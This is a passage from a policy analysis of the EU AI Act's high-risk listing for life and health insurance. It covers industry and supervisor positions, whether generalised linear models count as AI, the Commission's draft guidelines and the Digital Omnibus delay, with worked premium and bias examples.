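| Article 13, information for deployers | GDPR, Articles 5 and 13 to 15 | Limited. The GDPR informs the applicant, whereas Article 13 informs the company using the system |

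The GDPR would be a closer counterpart to Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right.

The federation offered these pairs as examples, so the list may not be complete, but it includes no counterpart to Article 10, which covers bias in data. The federation also asked the Commission for guidance showing where Solvency II and the IDD already meet the Act's requirements and where insurers must do more. That request is reasonable and more modest than the federation's earlier claim that the listing would only duplicate existing rules.

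### EIOPA's Opinion of August 2025

The best evidence for Insurance Europe's argument is EIOPA's 2025 Opinion, which explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. The Opinion covers systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk, such as those that price motor policies or handle claims. EIOPA says the Opinion creates no new requirements.

The Opinion bases expectations similar to the AI Act's on the general duties in Solvency II, the IDD and DORA. Insurers should make reasonable efforts to remove biases from their data, including unlawful proxies, and keep records of how they trained and tested a system. They should monitor its results, using fairness metrics where appropriate, and give customers a way to seek redress. How much an insurer must do depends on the risk. If supervisors enforce these expectations, existing law will cover much of what Article 10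 covers.

Insurance Europe resisted this reading when EIOPA consulted on the draft. Its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) repeats that the existing framework is sufficient, but objects that the frequent use of "should" could turn EIOPA's expectations into obligations. Insurance Europe asked EIOPA to delete anything that Solvency II, the IDD or other cited laws do not explicitly cover, or to label it as a suggestion. It also warned of dual supervision in countries where an authority other than the insurance supervisor oversees high-risk AI.

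Some of the federation's objections were practical and well-founded. The draft called for data "free of bias", which the federation thought unrealistic because some biases become visible only once a model is in use. The final text refers to reasonable efforts instead. The federation also pointed out that insurers may not have access to the training data for systems they buy.

The federation wanted EIOPA to remove its list of fairness metrics, which it said had no specific link to insurance. EIOPA kept the list as an illustration, with a warning that some metrics can conflict with actuarial fairness, under which customers with the same risk pay the same price. One metric, demographic parity, requires that different groups receive favourable outcomes at equal rates. A life insurer that applied it to age would have to offer standard terms to 75-year-olds as often as to 25-year-olds.

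These objections nevertheless weaken the federation's main argument. If Solvency II and the IDD require insurers to look for bias, EIOPA was only describing the law; otherwise, Article 10 fills a gap in insurance law.

### The case for listing

Consumer organisations such as BEUC wanted the high-risk list to cover more of the insurance sector. BETTER FINANCE (2025), which represents life insurance policyholders at European level, welcomed EIOPA's draft Opinion and argued that insurers should assess the risks of every AI system they use. It wants proportionate safeguards, including human oversight and effective redress, where a system threatens customers' interests.

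Some of the best evidence that a legal ban may not be enough comes from Italian motor insurance. In 2021 researchers led by Alessandro Fabris published an audit of quotes from a price comparison site. They found that drivers' sex and birthplace directly affected the price, despite rules against using them. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos could pay €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

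The audit does not show that AI caused these differences, since a simple table of surcharges could also produce them. It also concerns a type of insurance that point 5(c) does not cover. There is much less public evidence on AI pricing in life and health insurance. But the Italian case shows that insurers' prices can break equality law for some time before anyone outside the company notices.

### A worked example

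Suppose a health insurer charges a basic premium of €1,000, and its model adds 15%, or €150, for an occupation held mostly by women. The insurer has 10,000 female and 10,000 male customers, of whom 1,000 women and 250 men work in this occupation. One in ten women pays the surcharge, compared with one in forty men, so it costs women an average of €15 and men €3.75.

Solvency II requires the insurer to manage its pricing risk and use reliable data, but a surcharge that is too high does not threaten its solvency. Under the IDD, a supervisor could object to an arbitrary surcharge as unfair. The GDPR entitles an applicant to know that the insurer uses data on her occupation. If the insurer fully automates the decision, she is also entitled to an explanation and generally to a human review. She might learn that her job adds €150 to her premium, but not that four in five of those who pay the surcharge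 are women.

The Gender Directive is the law most likely to determine whether the surcharge is legal. The insurer could compare women in the occupation with other women of similar age and health, and do the same for men. If both groups cost about 15% more to insure, perhaps because the work causes back injuries, occupation is a risk factor in its own right and the surcharge is probably lawful. If neither group costs more, the model is using occupation as a stand-in for sex and the surcharge is probably unlawful. But the directive does not require the insurer to make this comparison before someone complains.

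Under the AI Act, the provider would have to examine the data for such a bias before supplying the model. The insurer would have to consider in its fundamental rights impact assessment whether the model could harm women in this occupation. Neither duty would prohibit the 15% surcharge, and neither would apply if the insurer added it to a motor policy.

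## The dispute since 2024 over statistical models, guidelines and dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with life and health insurance on the high-risk list, and Insurance Europe's requests became more modest. In its papers on the Digital Omnibus, from October 2025 and March 2026, it asks the EU to place GLMs outside the Act, drop or simplify some of the duties, and give insurers more time. It does not ask the EU to delete point 5(c).

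The request on GLMs could matter most. If a GLM is not an AI system, an insurer that uses one to price life cover has none of the high-risk duties, even though point 5(c) lists that use.

### How a GLM sets a life premium

A typical pricing GLM starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic of the applicant. Suppose non-smokers aged 40 die at a rate of 0.001 per year and the applicant is a 50-year-old smoker. If the age factor is 2.46 and the smoker factor is 2, the applicant's estimated death rate is 0.001 × 2.46 × 2 = 0.00492 per year. With a sum insured of €200,000, the expected yearly claim is €984.

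The model itself works with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

log(death rate) = −6.91 + 0.09 × (years above 40) + 0.69 × (1 for a smoker, 0 otherwise)

Being ten years over 40 adds 0.9 to the sum, and e^0.9 is 2.46. An actuary chooses which characteristics go into the equation and in what form. Software then estimates the three numbers from the insurer's past data, usually by finding the values that make the recorded deaths most probable. The actuary checks the result and may adjust it.

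A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the straight line for age with a smooth curve that the software also estimates from data. It normally still adds up a separate effect for each characteristic.

Anyone can read such a model and see that the applicant's expected claim would be €492 without the smoking. A neural network has no single smoker factor. It might triple the estimated death rate for smokers in one occupation and barely change it for those in another, without anyone specifying that combination. A GLM can include such an interaction only if an actuary adds it.

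The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) illustrates the difference by fitting both kinds of model to the same motor insurance data. The GLM's predicted claim rate changes smoothly with age, while the network's rises and falls irregularly in places. Because the association generated the data for this comparison, the results show how the models can differ but are not evidence about the models insurers use.

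### Does a GLM "infer"?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions. Recital 12 excludes systems that only follow rules "defined solely by natural persons" and describes inference as going beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling.

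The Commission's departments disagreed about whether the definition of an AI system covers regression. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute over logistic regression, which lenders widely use for credit scoring, had delayed the Commission's guidelines on the definition. The Commission approved the guidelines on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July.

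The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give insurers some support. Paragraph 42 excludes from the definition systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission reasons that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and says that many years of use may indicate this.

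It is unclear whether this paragraph excludes regression itself or only systems that make such calculations faster. It also does not name GLMs as a class. The life insurance model above belongs to the same family as linear and logistic regression but is neither. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal blog post, welcomed the suggestion that regression could be out of scope but said the guidelines' examples "lack an obvious underlying logic".

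The German actuaries argue that a GLM does not meet the definition for three reasons. It is not autonomous, because experts specify the equation that determines every decision it makes. It does not adapt, because its parameters change only when people update them. And it does not infer in the relevant sense, because every output follows reproducibly from the equation.

The second and third arguments are hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt, so one that never does can still be AI. The Commission also takes inference to refer to the building phase, when a system derives a model from data. Estimating a smoker factor from past deaths looks very much like supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known outcomes.

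The German association goes further and says that clustering and principal component analysis also fall outside the definition. But the Commission lists clustering and dimensionality reduction as machine learning techniques, and principal component analysis is a standard form of dimensionality reduction.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) took the opposite view a day after the Commission approved the guidelines. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that paragraph 42 covers regression only as an aid to optimisation, and that logistic regression falls within the Act when it is used to make decisions about people. ICCL also argues that, under Recital 12, any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing, and that a method's age is irrelevant. Its example is eligibility for public benefits, but its reasoning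 applies equally to insurance.

Given the wording of the Act, ICCL has the better argument about GLMs that software fits to data. The result is a little odd, however, because two insurers could charge an applicant on the basis of the same €984 and be classified differently. An insurer that took the factors 2.46 and 2 from a table its underwriters drew up by judgement would be following rules set by people, while one that estimated the same factors from claims would probably be using AI.

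### Who wants to exclude GLMs, and from what

In October 2025 Insurance Europe asked for "explicit clarification" that traditional statistical methods, including generalised linear models (GLMs), fall outside the AI Act altogether. It argued that this would avoid inconsistent interpretations and unnecessary work for companies and supervisors, and would focus the definition of AI on inference and autonomy. It had already complained in 2021 that the Commission's definition was too broad.

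EIOPA, the supervisor, made a narrower request in its *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026), which it sent to Parliament, the Council and the Commission on 13 April 2026. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA's call* (2026) describes the letter's two proposed amendments to the Digital Omnibus. One would let the European financial supervisors contribute to the AI Office's guidelines on financial services. The other would exclude GLMs and GAMs under human supervision from the high-risk class when insurers use them for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

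In 2026 EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, proposed an amendment that would exclude generalised linear models (GLMs) from point 5(c) but keep the point in place for other models. According to MLex, EIOPA argued that GLMs have been in use since the 1980s and are not autonomous. MLex's headline, *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026), wrongly attributes the proposal to insurers. In 2022 EIOPA had advised against listing any insurance use at that stage.

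The two requests differ most clearly in motor insurance. A motor GLM is not high-risk, so EIOPA's amendment would not affect it. Under Insurance Europe's request, the same GLM would not be an AI system, and EIOPA's 2025 Opinion on AI governance would presumably not apply to it.

The Actuarial Association of Europe, which represents national actuarial associations, supports both approaches. In *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), its response to the Commission's later consultation, the association argues that GLMs generally do not meet the definition of AI. It also asks for an exception in point 5(c) for systems "relying solely on" GLMs and GAMs under human supervision. Because of the word "solely", the exception would probably not cover a system that used a neural network to score medical reports and entered the score in a GLM.

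| Organisation | Models to exclude | Exclude from |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance Europe, October 2025 | Traditional statistical methods, including GLMs | The whole Act |
| EIOPA, April 2026 | GLMs and GAMs under human supervision | The high-risk class, for life and health insurance |
| German Association of Actuaries, June 2026 | GLMs, GAMs and comparable methods that are transparent, specified by experts and do not adapt themselves | The whole Act |
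| Actuarial Association of Europe, July 2026 | GLMs, GAMs, mortality-table methods and similar techniques | The whole Act, with an exception in point 5(c) for GLMs and GAMs |

The European association stated in April 2026 that GLMs fall outside the definition of AI under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. That overstates what the Commission wrote, since paragraph 42 names only linear and logistic regression. In a note on EIOPA's Opinion, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) had itself called for the boundary between high-risk AI and models such as GLMs to be addressed explicitly.

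The German actuaries also report support from the European Central Bank, which made a similar argument for financial services, and from the German insurers' association. They say that BaFin, the German financial supervisor, wants a narrower and more pragmatic definition of AI.

Their best argument for an exception is about incentives rather than the age of the method. If a readable GLM carries the same duties as a neural network, insurers have one less reason to prefer the GLM, and applicants may end up with prices that nobody can explain. This effect may be limited, because insurers can document and test a GLM much more cheaply than a network.

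But a readable model can still discriminate. The 15% surcharge in the health insurance example above could be a factor of 1.15 in a GLM, and everyone in the pricing department could see it without knowing whether it is a proxy for sex. Excluding the GLM would also remove the duty to examine its data for this kind of bias.

The European actuaries told the Commission that correlates of sensitive characteristics, such as postcodes, can produce indirect discrimination, and suggested that insurers might have to justify and monitor their use. Such a duty would be useful for GLMs too, because a postcode factor has the same effect in a simple model as in a complex one.

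EIOPA returned to the subject on 10 July 2026 with its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026), this time addressed to the Commission. Parliament and the Council had adopted the Digital Omnibus two days earlier, apparently without the exclusion EIOPA sought. On 14 July the European actuaries were still asking the Commission to amend point 5(c) as EIOPA had proposed.

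The Commission could make such a change without a new law. Article 7(3) of the Act allows it to amend or remove a high-risk use by delegated act, but only if the systems concerned no longer pose significant risks and the overall level of protection does not fall. Supporters of the exclusion would therefore have to show that GLMs are safe for applicants, and long use alone is not sufficient evidence of that.

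### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. The general part, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), confirms that a system must meet the definition of AI before it can be classified as high-risk, and refers to the 2025 guidelines for an explanation of that definition. The new guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

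The insurance section of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) does not mention generalised linear models. One of its examples of a high-risk system assesses life insurance applications using data such as age, health and occupation, and "relies on mortality tables". The Commission assumes that this system is AI, so the example does not make every mortality table a high-risk system. But the Commission does not explain why the system counts as AI, which is the question actuaries wanted it to settle.

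Paragraph 314 of the draft states, without giving a reason, that IBIPs are not life or health insurance for the purposes of point 5(c). Insurance Europe had requested this exclusion in 2023, but the legislators did not write it into the Act. An insurer's model for assessing an applicant for €200,000 of life cover would therefore be high-risk if the cover were sold as an ordinary policy, but not if it were part of an IBIP. The European actuaries warn of this kind of arbitrage and want the Commission to consider the risk rather than the product's legal form.

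Paragraph 317, by contrast, includes personal pension products to the extent that they can significantly affect a person's livelihood in old age. PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, wants the Commission to delete the reference because point 5(c) does not mention pensions and guidelines should not extend the law. That is a strong objection. The Commission relies on the purpose of point 5(c) to include pensions, but an IBIP can also hold much of a person's savings for old age. The European actuaries accept that pensions are included but want the term defined and the same treatment for GLMs.

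The draft also includes private long-term care insurance, accident and sickness cover, and credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies. It leaves out claims management, and product design when no individual's risk is at issue. The actuaries asked why claims are left out, since a refused claim can affect a person as much as an exclusion in the policy. They also suggested adding fully automated underwriting to Annex III, along with automated claims decisions that materially affect access to benefits.

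Solvency II internal models are covered in more detail. An insurer may use these models of its own risks, with its supervisor's approval, to calculate how much capital it must hold. It must also show that it uses the model widely in running the business, which raises the question of whether the model could be classified as high-risk because of its link to pricing.

Under the draft, an internal model used only to calculate capital is not high-risk, but a system that also prices individual life or health policies is. If the insurer has two separate systems, and the pricing system only uses results from the capital model, only the pricing system is high-risk. The Commission leaves the boundary between systems to be assessed case by case. Its worked examples come from banking, and the actuaries asked for equivalent guidance on insurance.

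According to Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, the European association also asked the Commission to accept sign-off by an insurer's actuarial function as meaningful human oversight. This could help an insurer meet the Act's oversight duty, but it would not take a pricing model out of the high-risk class, because the Article 6(3) exception never applies to systems that profile people. Also, an actuary who approves a model does not normally review its result for each applicant.

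The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July, and Insurance Europe does not appear to have published a response. Business groups complained that the draft left legal uncertainties and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*).

### The Digital Omnibus and the new start date

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would instead start them six months after a decision that standards and guidance were ready. In March 2026, Insurance Europe welcomed the delay but objected that insurers would not know the date in advance. It asked for a fixed date, with at least six months' notice if the supporting measures were not ready by then. It also asked the legislators to deal with the postponement separately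 and quickly.

Insurers got their fixed date, 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original. The legislators did not separate the postponement from the rest of the package. The warning about timing proved justified, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duties would have begun.

The delay may have a lasting effect on models already in use. Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems in service before a cut-off date need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The general part of the draft guidelines gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the insurance part refers to the date on which the high-risk rules apply. If the insurance part is right, an insurer could introduce a life pricing model in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting the high-risk duties.

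Much would then depend on what counts as a significant change. Insurers regularly re-estimate their models with new data. The European actuaries asked the Commission to confirm that such updates alone do not change a system's classification. If authorities likewise decided that these updates are not significant changes under Article 111(2), a GLM could keep its exemption through many annual updates.

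Under the postponement, insurers also would not have to make a fundamental rights impact assessment until December 2027. Insurance Europe wanted the EU to drop or simplify this requirement.

In its third request, the federation supported a Commission proposal to stop requiring providers to register systems that qualify for the Article 6(3) exception. It argued that insurers would benefit because most of their potentially high-risk systems only do preparatory work, such as data extraction, document summarisation and triage. The proposal would not help insurers with pricing models, which cannot qualify for the exception.

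The savings also look small. Insurance Europe cites a Commission estimate that about 222,750 companies might have to register AI systems, and that the change would save up to €148,500 a year if a fifth of them qualified for the exception. That is little more than €3 a year for each qualifying company.

A change to the rules on sensitive data could be more useful to insurers. The Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The text that the Council of the EU confirmed in May 2026 extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Insurance Europe had welcomed the proposal. A motor insurer could use the permission to check whether its prices disadvantage an ethnic group. But the permission covers only AI, so if the EU placed GLMs outside the Act, as the federation asked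 in October 2025, insurers presumably could not use it to test them.
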